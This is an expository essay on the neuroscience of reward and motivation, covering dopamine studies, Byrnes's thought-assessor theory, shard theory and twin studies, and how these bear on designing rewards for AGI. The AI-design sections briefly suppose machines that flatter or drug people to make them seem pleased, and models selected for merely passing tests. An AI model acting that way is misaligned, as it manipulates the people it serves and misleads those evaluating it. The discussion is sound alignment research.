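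In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice came as a surprise. After training, the neurons fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and they paused when the expected juice did not arrive.

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) challenged this account in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn backwards, by working out which events precede an important outcome more often than chance would explain. Dopamine would then convey these causal associations, and its release would often look like a prediction error without being one. To distinguish the two accounts, they measured dopamine release in the striatum of mice. In one test, the mice received drops of sugar water at random times. A prediction error should stay the same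 or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but the dopamine response grew with experience.

Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) defended the older account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in anticipation after the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. This result conflicts with Jeong and colleagues' model. A prediction-error model can explain it if it assigns a value to the wait between trials. Unannounced rewards raise that value, so the odour is a smaller improvement over waiting.

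In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (2024), Eric Garr and colleagues found that a causal-learning model explained dopamine responses in rats better than a standard prediction-error model did. The dispute continues, and it is hard to settle because a prediction-error model can fit many different results if the modeller is free to choose what counts as a situation.

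Byrnes's division of the brain doesn't depend on the outcome, since even an animal that learns by working backwards needs something to make sugar worth learning about. The outcome is more likely to undermine a more detailed part of his theory, his tentative suggestion that dopamine also carries the signals that teach the brain to connect instincts with ideas.

### How an instinct can respond to an idea

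An innate circuit could reward an animal for eating sugar because taste receptors detect it. Shame is harder to explain. Adam Marblestone, who argued in 2016 that evolution probably gave the brain many specialised training signals, describes the difficulty in Asterisk magazine. If he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, he will feel ashamed, and on Byrnes's theory the feeling comes largely from his steering subsystem. But his cortex learned the concept of a scientist during his life, so evolution could not have arranged in advance which neurons would represent it.

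This is a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how symbols in a system get connected to what they stand for. Knowing roughly where in the cortex a kind of information ends up would not be enough to solve it. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive involves the same kinds of information as hearing that Fang does, but you might react very differently to each.

Byrnes's solution is a set of *thought assessors*, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He thinks most of them are in and around the striatum, including part of the amygdala. A fear of spiders would develop as follows:

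1. An innate visual detector in the brainstem responds to something small and skittering, and the steering subsystem raises the heart rate.
2. At the same moment, a pattern of activity in the cortex represents the spider.
3. A thought assessor receives signals from many parts of the cortex and tries to predict the rise in arousal. It strengthens the connections that help it predict and weakens the others.
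4. Later, somebody says there is a spider behind you. The detector has nothing to respond to, but the words activate the learned pattern, the assessor predicts arousal, and the steering subsystem acts on the prediction.

The steering subsystem receives a prediction about one of its own signals, over a connection with a fixed meaning, rather than the concept of a spider. According to Marblestone, Byrnes expects hundreds or even thousands of assessors, for reactions such as crying, goosebumps or fleeing. One predicts *valence*, roughly how rewarding a thought is overall.

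A commenter on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in which Byrnes applies the theory to social life, objected that this process isn't selective enough. The commenter argued that it would make you afraid of exercise bikes if a spider landed on the one in your basement. Byrnes replied that noticing a spider forces your attention onto it, so fewer other ideas are active than the commenter assumed. He agreed that you might still learn a faint association with the bike.

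A simple learning rule shows why it would usually stay faint. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights of all the active ideas, and after each event, each of those weights changes by 0.2 times the error. When the spider lands, arousal is 1 and the prediction is 0, so "spider", "exercise bike" and "basement" each gain a weight of 0.2. Next week you see an exercise bike in a gym, and nothing happens. The prediction is 0.2, the error is −0.2, and the weight for the bike falls to 0.16. It keeps falling each time you see a bike and nothing happens, while the weight for spiders rises each time one startles you.

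### Compassion, spite and the wish for approval

In the 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes asks how a social instinct could respond to something as abstract as an insult. His answer combines visual detectors in the brainstem, supervised learning in the amygdala, and the brainstem's control over attention and learning rates. The web version explains the circuits one at a time.

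Suppose you meet a colleague, Zoe, who is under stress. An innate detector responds to her face and switches on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off your attention to your own bodily feelings. The part of your cortex that represents feelings can then respond to your thoughts about Zoe, and her expression activates your concept of stress. A thought assessor has learned from your own experience to associate this concept with stress in your body, so it responds too. Because the conspecific signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.

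Byrnes calls this a *transient empathetic simulation*. It happens involuntarily, without a deliberate effort to take Zoe's point of view. It works only if the assessor stops learning at that moment. Otherwise, the assessor would learn to stop responding to Zoe's stress, because it is a poor predictor of yours.

The steering subsystem still has to turn this information into a motive. Byrnes suggests that it also tracks whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and how important the encounter feels. He draws a circuit and gives no equation, but one could approximate it as

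*v* = *a* × *f* × *p*,

where *p* is how pleased the other person seems, *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *a* is your level of arousal, and *v* is how good or bad the experience is for you. Suppose Zoe is displeased (*p* = −0.5) and the encounter matters to you (*a* = 2). If she is a friend (*f* = 1), *v* is −1, and you feel something like compassion. If she is an enemy (*f* = −1), *v* is +1, and you enjoy her displeasure. The same circuit therefore produces compassion and spite.

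Byrnes thinks the circuit also produces the desire to be liked. It responds most strongly when people make eye contact with you or call your name, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. You therefore learn to want people to feel pleased *about you*. He tentatively predicts that people with weak arousal responses, such as thrill-seekers, will care more about status relative to compassion, because glimpsing a stranger hardly affects them but eye contact still does. He says he hasn't checked this, but psychologists could do so without recording from neurons.

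Byrnes is very confident about the two subsystems, the innate detectors and the assessors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about the circuits for compassion and spite. Animal experiments haven't confirmed those circuits. In two studies he cites, rats chose the maze arm that helped another rat, and released trapped rats they felt friendly towards. He points out that they might do this just because they find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

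Another commenter suggested that people might have innate responses to facial expressions, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This is a good reply to a theory that relies entirely on faces, but voices and touch could also trigger innate responses.

### Cell types and social circuits

The broadest evidence for the two subsystems comes from maps of cell types. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (2023), Jonah Langlieb, Nina Sachdev and colleagues identified cell types across the whole mouse brain by which genes were active in individual cell nuclei, then located those types in slices of tissue. They found a surprising diversity of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most types, and one had estimated that it might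 contain 1,000.

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, whose laboratories produced that atlas, have since interpreted it in much the same way as Byrnes. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports that larger learning regions have many more neurons but few additional types, while in steering regions the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. The pattern in learning regions resembles how engineers enlarge a neural network by adding more of the same units. As an illustration with invented exponents, if the number of types were proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 0.2 in learning regions and 1.2 in steering regions, doubling the neurons would increase the number of types by 15% in learning regions and 130% in steering regions.

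Chen and Macosko explain this by proposing that each innate behaviour needs its own hardware. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in sequence and adjust for breathing and for what is in the mouth. They use Byrnes's names for the two subsystems and his comparison with "business logic" (the part of a program that handles a company's particular rules), so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

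The atlas is good evidence that the genome specifies a lot of detail in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but anyone who knew how many reflexes these regions control might have expected that. Much of the variety in their cells could serve breathing and swallowing and have little to do with teaching the cortex. The atlas is only weak evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, because innate modules could consist of specific connections between cells of the same type, which a survey of gene activity could miss. Byrnes also says that the cortex would still count as learning from scratch if it contained 50,000 different learning algorithms, so a great variety of cells there would not have refuted him.

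Studies of particular circuits are more relevant to social motives. For *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Ding Liu and colleagues in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard separated mice from their companions and later reunited them. They report two groups of neurons in the preoptic area of the hypothalamus. One is active during isolation and drives the mice to seek company, while the other is active at reunion and signals that they have had enough company. The mice needed touch to satisfy the drive. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech has described a different set of hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating.

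These results fit Byrnes's claim that simple sensory cues activate innate social drives, and they count against the view that social motives come entirely from culture or reasoning. They don't count against evolutionary psychologists, who also believe in innate social drives and can accept that some are in the hypothalamus, or against shard theory, which combines innate rewards with learning during life. The results also concern wanting company, which is different from caring how others feel.

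The evidence in people consists of isolated cases. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Stimulation deep in the brain can therefore set off complicated emotions, but those emotions may arise elsewhere, since the stimulation also affects connected regions.

Byrnes proposes that laughter begins with an innate circuit in the hypothalamus that responds to mild signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe. Marblestone writes that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, Natalie Gloveli and colleagues (2023) found neurons in that region that fired strongly when an experimenter tickled or played with young rats. Anxiety suppressed these neurons, and switching off the region disrupted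 both play and the response to tickling.

The periaqueductal gray is in the midbrain, so the result supports Byrnes's theory that laughter comes from the steering subsystem but not his guess about the hypothalamus. The effect of anxiety is what he would expect if laughter requires safety. However, some other region might detect the right conditions and then trigger these neurons to produce the laughter. In an earlier study of tickling, Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht (2016) made rats vocalise by stimulating the part of the cortex that represents the trunk. This fits Byrnes's theory if the cortex has learned to trigger an innate response, but it also fits the view that the cortex has its own innate role in play.

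### Birdsong and the variety of dopamine signals

Byrnes's proposal requires the brain to compute rewards from its own learned knowledge as well as from food and pain. Songbirds provide the clearest example. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in zebra finches as the birds sang, and sometimes played a distorted sound over part of the song. The neurons fired less after a distorted note and more when the distortion could have come but didn't. No food was involved, so the signal must have come from the bird's evaluation of its own singing. In 2023, Andrea Roeser and colleagues found that these error signals weakened when a male sang to a female, and that the neurons responded to her calls instead.

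Marblestone suggests that the bird has something like a thought assessor that compares its song with the one it memorised from its tutor. The experiments show that dopamine can reflect an internal standard, and that social context can change which standard applies. But Gadagkar and colleagues varied the distortion, and did not measure how closely each note matched the tutor's. The results would also fit a bird in which a learned region compares the songs and sends the result to the dopamine neurons without predicting any innate signal. To favour Byrnes's account, an experiment would have to identify the steering signal that trained the comparison.

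His account also requires the brain to have many teaching signals. If every part of the striatum received the same reward prediction error, an assessor for goosebumps could not learn anything different from an assessor for hunger. In fruit flies, the signals are clearly separate. In *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic for associative learning*, Yoshinori Aso and colleagues (2014) mapped the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly's brain. They counted 20 types of dopamine neuron and 15 compartments, with each type connecting to only one or two compartments.

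A fly's brain is very different from a mammal's, but there is similar evidence from mice. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli* (2018), William Menegas and colleagues showed that dopamine at the tail of the striatum responded to new and intense stimuli but not to the value of rewards. Mice without the neurons that supply this dopamine still backed away from such stimuli at first, but did not learn to keep avoiding them. This finding supports Byrnes more specifically than the cell atlas does, because it shows a separate teaching signal for threat. However, it brings the number of known signals in that part of the mouse brain to only about two, far fewer than hundreds.

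Some of the variety in mammals' dopamine signals may have a simpler explanation. Rachel Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity*, showed that dopamine neurons could respond differently even if they all learned about a single reward, if each received information about different features of the scene. To distinguish their model from Byrnes's, experimenters could change one innate reaction, such as fear, while keeping the reward and the scene the same, and check whether only the corresponding dopamine signal changed. They would need enough animals to detect a small difference, and neuroscience studies often have low statistical power.

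### Innate structure in the cortex

Newborn animals provide the most direct test of whether the cortex learns from scratch. If it does, other parts of the brain must produce everything useful that a newborn does. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. They also argue that researchers have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

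The cortex nevertheless has a good deal of structure at birth. Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone (2017) scanned newborn macaques and found that their visual areas already formed an orderly set of maps of the visual field. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of human babies one to four days old and found a stronger response to upright face-like patterns than to inverted ones. The response apparently came from cortical areas that process faces in adults.

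Orderly maps are compatible with Byrnes's theory, because he allows the genome to specify wiring. Another experiment with macaques supports the theory more directly. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues report that monkeys they raised without ever seeing a face did not develop the face-specialised areas that other macaques have, although they developed areas for other kinds of object. The results from babies are more of a challenge to the theory, but the babies had seen faces for up to four days, and a response in the cortex doesn't show that the cortex was controlling their behaviour.

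To refute Byrnes's theory, an experiment would have to show that an animal does something useful the first time it has the chance, that it couldn't have learned to do it, and that the cortex, striatum or cerebellum is responsible. For example, experimenters could raise young animals that had never encountered a predator, show them one, and temporarily silence either the cortex or the relevant part of the brainstem. If silencing the cortex abolished a specific and appropriate response, and the brainstem could produce nothing similar without the cortex, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The experimenters would also have to show that the cortex had selected the response rather than just keeping the animal alert.

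Byrnes would not be surprised by minor exceptions, so one small group of cells probably wouldn't change his mind. He also points out that a baby could begin learning in the womb. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the nervous system generates its own activity before birth. If the genome shapes that activity and the cortex learns from it, the result is both innate and learned from scratch. His dispute with people who talk about evolutionary pretraining would then be partly about words.

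Evidence about newborns also can't establish where adult motives come from, and Byrnes has a separate argument for tracing all of them to the steering subsystem. He argues that a cortex without steering could only learn to predict its inputs, so it would have beliefs about what is the case but none about what ought to be. He appeals to Hume's law, the principle about "is" and "ought" that Kim and colleagues use against imitating people. But Hume's law is about which conclusions follow from which premises, so it doesn't rule out a brain acquiring a desire through a causal process that isn't a valid argument. The experiments on rodents are better support, since researchers have found groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and social contact, and others that control aggression.

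### Designing a reward function

Byrnes studies these circuits because he expects someone to build brain-like AGI without knowing how to reward it. In *My AGI safety research*, written at the end of 2024, he imagines programmers who try obvious reward functions, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and adjust the reward. In this scenario, the method works until the system reaches some level of ability, then fails dangerously. He hopes the programmers will then look for better ideas in the research literature, and he wants some to be there.

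If his theory is right, a machine's reward function can depend on what the machine is thinking as well as on what it does. Programmers can't write a rule that rewards concern for human welfare, because they can't identify in advance the form in which the machine will learn its own concept of welfare. They could instead start with crude signals and add something like thought assessors to connect those signals with the concepts the machine learns.

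Designers would not want to copy the human circuit exactly, because a machine with a working friend-or-enemy signal would be capable of spite. Fixing the signal at "friend" would remove the spite, but the machine would still be motivated to make people *seem* pleased, and flattery or drugs might achieve this more reliably than help. People with this circuit can also avoid distress by not thinking about those who suffer. Byrnes accepts that this happens, for example when carers burn out and leave their jobs, and finds it puzzling that people pay attention to a suffering friend at all. A designer would have to solve the same puzzle for a machine.

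The circuit also relies on a body. The assessor that responds to Zoe's stress learned from your own stress, so in a machine with no feelings or equivalent internal states, it would have nothing to learn from. Some researchers have tried training language models with empathy-inspired methods, but those models have no steering subsystem, so the results don't test Byrnes's account of the brain.

Even the right reward function would not be enough to align a machine. On Byrnes's theory, the same circuit makes one person compassionate and another hungry for admiration, depending on how they react to others and what they experience. The programmers would therefore have to design the machine's training environment together with its reward. They would also have to anticipate changes in its circumstances. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which migrate according to the length of the day,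 while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. The warming climate has changed when the plants grow but not when the caribou migrate, so the two are now less well matched. A fixed reward that worked well in training could likewise stop working when a machine's circumstances change.

One reviewer of Byrnes's research programme doubted that it would produce a description of human motivation that engineers could program directly into a machine. The reviewer still thought the programme useful, because a machine that learns human values might need approximate figures for some features of the human mind. Much less of the theory would have to be right for this purpose, since a rough description of how people come to care about each other could improve the machine's model of humans even if nobody copied the brain circuit involved.

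### If language models reach general intelligence

Marblestone is enthusiastic about the theory. But he concedes that Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety" if large enough language models can become generally intelligent without learning continuously or having an explicit model of the world, as many AI researchers believe. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

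Byrnes expects the condition to fail. In December 2024, he guessed that the training methods of the time would plateau before they produced transformative AI, and that researchers would turn to more brain-like designs. Language models have kept improving since then, so his guess is less plausible now. He argues in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that they still can't found a company and grow it over several years without human help. That is evidence that they are not yet general intelligences by his standard, but not that they will stop improving.

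Marblestone may concede slightly too much. Byrnes says that the problem of specifying a reward applies to reinforcement learning agents in general, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train language models too. Those developers have to decide what to reward, and could borrow an idea from Byrnes, such as having many separate training signals. But recordings from mice and finches would provide little evidence that the idea worked in a language model, so the developers would have to train one to find out.

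## Heredity, development and evolution

Brain recordings can show which cells make a mouse seek company, but they reveal little about how a person comes to value honesty, a career or a particular friend. Researchers cannot raise children under controlled conditions to find out, so they compare twins, follow people as they grow up, and reason about what natural selection could have produced. How people acquire values matters to anyone who treats them as a precedent for machine motivation. If the genome builds most values into the brain, engineers might have to build them into a machine, but a suitable training process might be enough if people learn most of their values from simple rewards.

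### Shard theory and the genome

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner take the second view in *shard theory*, which they set out in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. You tell a joke and your friend smiles. The smile activates your brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell the joke or to meet the friend. After many such events, you have a "shard", an influence on your decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. On this theory, your values are the whole collection of shards, which can conflict, for example when a friend calls while you are working.

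Pope and Turner therefore need a reason to think that the genome doesn't specify these values itself. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, draws one from a problem that AI developers face. Suppose developers want a machine that values trees. They expect it to form a concept of a tree during training, but they can't know in advance which parts of the network will represent the concept, or how. So they can't write a rule beforehand that finds the concept and rewards the machine for thinking about trees.

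The same problem arises with the genome and the brain. If the cortex starts out mostly random and learns its concepts, "death" will involve different neurons in different people, so the genome can't specify a circuit that makes a person afraid when, and only when, they think about death. It could specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive along predictable routes. Turner infers that the genome also can't directly detect that a person is thinking about their family, cheating on their partner or dealing with someone of higher status.

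Learned concepts might still form in predictable places. Almost everyone detects edges in the same part of the visual cortex, so perhaps the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same position relative to it. Turner replies that the brains of people blind from birth are laid out very differently, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss the concept. If people cared about each other because of that circuit, blind people should care less, and he assumes they don't. This shows that caring doesn't require such a circuit, though a brain could have more than one way of producing the same motive.

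Turner has since become less sure of the argument. In 2022, he estimated a 3% to 8% chance that the genome can reach such concepts. In October 2024, he raised this to 30% because of *gradient routing*, a technique for controlling which part of an artificial network learns what. If engineers can direct learning to a known location in a network, the genome may be able to do the same in the brain.

Even if the genome can't specify where a learned concept will be stored, and so can't wire a circuit to it in advance, it may be able to ensure that the connection forms later by providing examples for the brain to learn from. Byrnes's thought assessors would work this way.

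### Miller's critique and the evidence from twins

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks shard theory conflicts with behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he calls it a relatively "blank slate" theory that allows for a few innate rewards and leaves the rest to learning. He argues that nearly every value on which people differ, including political and religious ones, is partly heritable, and that growing up in the same household affects these values less than most people assume.

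Much of his evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let *a* be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes, and *c* the share that comes from the environment the twins have in common. If genetic effects simply add up, the correlations between twins should be

*r*(identical) = *a* + *c* and *r*(fraternal) = *a*/2 + *c*.

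Subtracting the second from the first and doubling the result gives Falconer's formula, named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

*a* = 2 × [*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)].

If the correlation is 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, the *heritability*, *a*, is 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4. The shared environment accounts for 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

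The formula sometimes gives the same estimates as a more elaborate model. For cooperativeness, *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations of 0.59 in 423 pairs of identical twins and 0.40 in 408 pairs of fraternal twins. The formula gives 0.38 for genes and 0.21 for the shared environment, as does the study's own model.

Smaller studies give less clear results. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) measured ten values in young Australian adults, including 133 identical and 138 fraternal twin pairs. For conformity, the correlation was 0.44 for identical pairs and 0.00 for fraternal pairs, so the formula gives a heritability of 0.88 and a shared environment of −0.44. A negative share is impossible, so either chance distorted the correlations or the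 formula's assumptions are wrong for this trait. The paper's own model, which excludes negative shares, put the heritability of conformity at 0.38, the highest of the ten. The lowest was 0, for achievement. The heritability of benevolence, the value closest to caring about others, was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.42. For seven of the ten values, the interval included zero.

Other studies have found similar or higher figures. Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, gave the same kind of questionnaire to German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 0.34 for the contrast between openness and conservation, and 0.49 for the contrast between concern for others and concern for oneself. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* reports heritabilities of 0.32 for altruism,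 0.25 for trust and 0.32 for authoritarianism. The shared environment accounted for less than 10% of the variation in altruism and in trust, but 30% in authoritarianism, almost as much as genes did.

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values and reports statistically significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range probably makes values look more heritable than they are, because a small study reaches significance only if its estimate happens to be large.

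Polderman and colleagues (2015) carried out the largest meta-analysis of twin studies, covering virtually every one published between 1958 and 2012. It included 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, though many pairs were counted more than once. Average heritability was 49%. For social values it was only about 30%, according to Bioscience Technology's *In-Depth Look at History's Largest Genetic Twin Study* (2015). Miller says that the shared family environment typically had negligible effects in this meta-analysis, but *Missing compared to what?* points out that it accounted for 17% of the variation on average.

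### How far to trust the estimates

Falconer's formula assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Felson (2014) notes that identical twins do have more similar environments, but that there is little evidence that this makes them turn out more alike. Even a small effect would matter, because the formula doubles it. If similar treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example above, the true heritability would be 0.3, not 0.4.

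Twins can also influence each other. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) studied the earnings of twins in the United States. The part of earnings that depends on which firm employs a person appeared to be heritable, but its estimated heritability fell substantially when the researchers excluded pairs who worked at the same firm. Estimates of how heritable values are may be distorted in the same way, since identical twins who are close may join a church or political party together.

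Twin studies can also underestimate heritability. People tend to marry people with similar views, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the genes that influence those views. If they shared 60%, the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins would reflect only 40% of the genetic effect, not the 50% usually assumed. Correlations of 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins would then imply a heritability of 0.5 instead of 0.4.

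Studies that measure DNA instead of comparing twins give much lower estimates of heritability. *Personality Genomics* gives a typical figure of 10% for personality traits, whereas Miller cites about 40% from a meta-analysis. The DNA studies count only the additive effects of common genetic variants, so they should miss some genetic influence, but twin studies may also exaggerate it. Estimates from family and adoption studies fall in between. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites a review that found 22% with these designs and 47% with twin studies.

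The exact figures are uncertain, but it would be hard to explain all of them if genes had no influence on values. Miller's critique requires little more than some genetic influence, but it does depend on heritability being evidence about how genes act.

### Why heritability doesn't reveal the mechanism

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a particular population is associated with genetic differences. Almost everyone is born with two hands because of their genes, but most people with only one lost the other in an accident, so the heritability of the number of hands is low. Similarly, a twin study would not detect a value that genes produced equally in everyone, or the effects of a culture that all the twins share.

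Miller accepts that behaviour genetics explains variation in traits, not how they develop. Polderman's co-authors likewise told Bioscience Technology that the twin design isn't suited to identifying genetic mechanisms. Pope relies on this distinction in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* on the forum LessWrong. He says his rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He argues that shard theory is about the mechanism by which genes influence values, and that it probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

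Suppose that people inherit different sensitivities to others' distress, and that half the variation in kindness comes from this sensitivity and half from experience. If the sensitivity is fully heritable, the heritability of kindness will be 0.5, even though no gene specifies the concept of kindness. A genome that did specify the concept could produce the same correlations in twins, so researchers can't use the correlations to tell which hypothesis is true.

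*The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study, reports a heritability of 0.51 for media use among young adults, and Miller himself published a twin study in 2012 on the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones. Natural selection can't have given anyone an innate concept of a smartphone, so genes must influence phone use through something more general, such as sociability or impatience. They could influence political values in the same way. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence of this, because it found that people's genetic scores for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotion, were associated with their values.

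Miller also argues that heritability often rises as people grow up, whereas he thinks shard theory implies that it should fall as learning takes over. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reviews studies in which genetic influence on conservatism is visible only after about age 20.

Byrnes, who commented on the critique, finds the rise in heritability unsurprising. He imagines a girl called Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing. She has a sheltered childhood and never hears such ideas, so she doesn't hold them. As an adult, she meets more people and reads more, comes across the ideas, and finds that they suit her. People with similar innate rewards will therefore adopt increasingly similar ways of life as they gain more choice. An innate political disposition that matured at 20 would produce the same rise, so the rise doesn't decide between the theories. But Alice's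 example refutes the claim that learning from innate rewards must make heritability fall.

Miller also argues that genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex, where most learning happens according to shard theory. Byrnes accepts the evidence but denies that it conflicts with the theory. An image-recognition network has a designed architecture before training, but all its information about images comes from training. The innate wiring of the cortex could similarly bias what a person learns without specifying any concept.

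Miller also thinks the genome argument proves too much, because the genome can't inspect a finished spine or retina either, yet it builds both. He points to jumping spiders, whose extra eyes detect predators behind them. In his view, those eyes encode a fear of death as surely as any circuit could. Turner agrees that evolution shaped people to avoid dying. He denies only that it did so with a circuit that detects the *thought* of death. His view allows for mechanisms like the spider's eye, which responds to light.

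The critique therefore doesn't refute shard theory, but the replies show that the theory predicts little about heredity. Pope and Turner describe the innate reward circuitry as crude, while Byrnes thinks it is intricate and might take thousands of lines of code to describe. If the circuitry can be as intricate as needed to fit the evidence, shard theory begins to resemble the evolutionary psychology that Miller defends.

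Researchers could measure twins' values along with their responses to simple rewards and threats. If those responses accounted for most of the genetic influence on values, that would support shard theory. If large and specific genetic influences remained, the theory's defenders would have to explain them another way.

Miller is also right that what people learn can depend on evolution. He cites Leda Cosmides and John Tooby's argument that the genome leaves out whatever a child's surroundings will reliably supply. It need not specify how objects fall, because every child will see objects fall. Human values may likewise rely on the years children spend depending on other people. An engineer who copied the brain's rewards but not those surroundings might get something very different.

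### The evolution analogy

A well-known argument also uses evolution as evidence that training tends to produce goals other than the intended ones. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but people don't make this their main goal, and many use contraception. In the discussion of Cameron Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021), one commenter describes evolution as the "programmer" of a man called Jim. His ancestors had to avoid poison, which is often bitter, so Jim dislikes bitter tastes and leaves his Brussels sprouts. By analogy, developers who select an AI system for doing what they want may get one that pursues something else that coincided with good performance during training.

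Pope rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, part of the series *Shard Theory* (2022) by Pope, Turner and colleagues. The host of the podcast AXRP (2023) describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution selected genomes, which build brains that then learn from rewards, so it never adjusted anyone's thoughts directly. AI training changes the network that acts, much as experience changes a brain.

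Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, so they had no desire to pass on their genes that evolution could strengthen. Evolution could only favor desires for things that went along with reproduction, such as sex and sweet food, and people came to want those. A language model, however, may already have a fairly good concept of what its developers intend, so training could in principle strengthen a desire to do it.

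There are at least three answers to Pope. The first is that the analogy may be meant only as a counterexample to the claim that selecting hard enough for a goal always produces a system that pursues the goal. Evolution can be a counterexample however different it is from AI training. But it doesn't show that AI training is *likely* to produce a system that doesn't pursue the goal, which is what most people who use the analogy want to establish.

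The second is that learning within a lifetime also misses its target, if the target is reward, because people learn from reward but also value other things, such as their children's welfare. Turner accepts this and has argued that trained systems don't end up pursuing reward. The lifetime analogy suggests that a machine will come to value some of the things that accompanied reward in training. This is more hopeful than the evolution analogy only if developers can predict which things.

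The third answer is that developers also do something like evolution. They build many models, test them, keep the ones that do well and change the training of the rest. This selects whole training processes by their results, as natural selection selected genomes, so it could favour models that merely do well on the tests. The weight the evolution analogy deserves then depends on how much of a system's behaviour comes from this selection rather than from training itself, which may vary between developers.

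Developers have abilities that neither analogy captures. Turner observes that evolution had many attempts and no foresight, while people can plan but may get few attempts at AGI. Byrnes compares developers with parents, who can't directly control their children's reward systems or read their thoughts. Developers choose the model's reward, and with good enough tools for inspecting the model, they could reward it for what it is thinking. They don't have such tools yet, so they share some of the parents' difficulty.

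### Learning from human kindness

Engineers who want to reproduce people's concern for each other could study how it works and try to copy it. Berg proposed this in 2021, arguing that a complete understanding of the brain's algorithms would include a recipe for a general intelligence "at least as aligned to our values as the typical human brain". He concentrated on the abilities to know what other people think, to know what they feel, and to feel it too (*affective empathy*). In later work, he suggested building a refined version of people's prosocial algorithms into an AGI and leaving out motives such as envy, though he conceded that some good motives may be hard to separate from bad ones. For example, someone who loves a neighbour may come to hate whoever harms that neighbour.

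The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger commented that the first two abilities would probably develop without special effort, because any system that predicts people well must work out what they think and feel. Prediction doesn't require empathy, since a system can predict suffering perfectly without caring about it. If he is right, engineers should concentrate on empathy.

Psychopathy is a natural test, because people with it show little empathy or remorse but often have normal intelligence. Berg expects that most of us wouldn't want a psychopath to judge a debate between AI systems, and concludes that we trust human judges partly for their prosocial instincts. This fits Hubinger's distinction, since being intelligent and understanding other people wouldn't be enough to earn our trust.

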